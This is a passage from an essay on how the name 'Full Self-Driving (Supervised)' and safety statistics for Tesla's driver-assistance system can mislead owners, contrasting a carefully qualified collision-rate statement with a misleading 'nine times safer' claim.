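People shorten the old name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", to "Full Self-Driving" or FSD, which describes a car that needs no driver. Its defenders can point out that anyone who reads "(Supervised)" and thinks about it will understand that somebody has to supervise, but the short version leaves that word out. "Assisted Driving" remains accurate when someone drops the maker's name.

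A better name probably won't reduce complacency much. In the IIHS's 2024 survey, owners of systems with modest names also expected too much of them, and drivers can learn to relax in a car that almost never errs, whatever the system is called. The name matters more before they get used to the system, when they decide whether to buy it, lend the car to a parent, or let it drive them home when they're tired.

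### Two ways of saying "safer"

A safety statistic can mislead as badly as a name, even if every number in it is correct. Here are two statements that a maker could write about FSD using Tesla's own North American data. The first is defensible:

> From January to October 2025, Teslas using FSD (Supervised) under their owners' supervision had about half as many major collisions per mile as Teslas driven manually on a similar mix of roads. Owners chose when to use FSD, and we did not adjust for weather, traffic or who was driving, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to FSD. These figures do not show how safely the car would drive without supervision.

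The second is misleading:

> FSD (Supervised) is nine times safer than a human driver. Please stay attentive.

The second statement credits the software for a record that human drivers helped to produce. "Safer" also suggests that a Tesla owner who switches on FSD will cut their own risk by a factor of nine, but the figure compares FSD with the average American vehicle, not with a Tesla driven by hand.

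Asking owners to stay attentive doesn't fix this, because someone who believes the software drives nine times better than they do has little reason to think their own attention adds anything. If they stop watching, they miss more errors, and the collision rate the maker advertises gets worse. The first statement avoids this problem because it tells owners that the result depends partly on their supervision.

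People may not read three sentences of qualifications on a poster, so an advertiser could use a shorter version: "Owners supervising FSD had half as many major collisions per mile as people driving Teslas by hand on similar roads. Some or all of that may be due to other differences." This would sell fewer cars than "nine times safer", but a maker that wants to make the stronger claim can first run a randomised trial to test whether switching on the system makes its owners safer, and then advertise whatever factor the trial finds.
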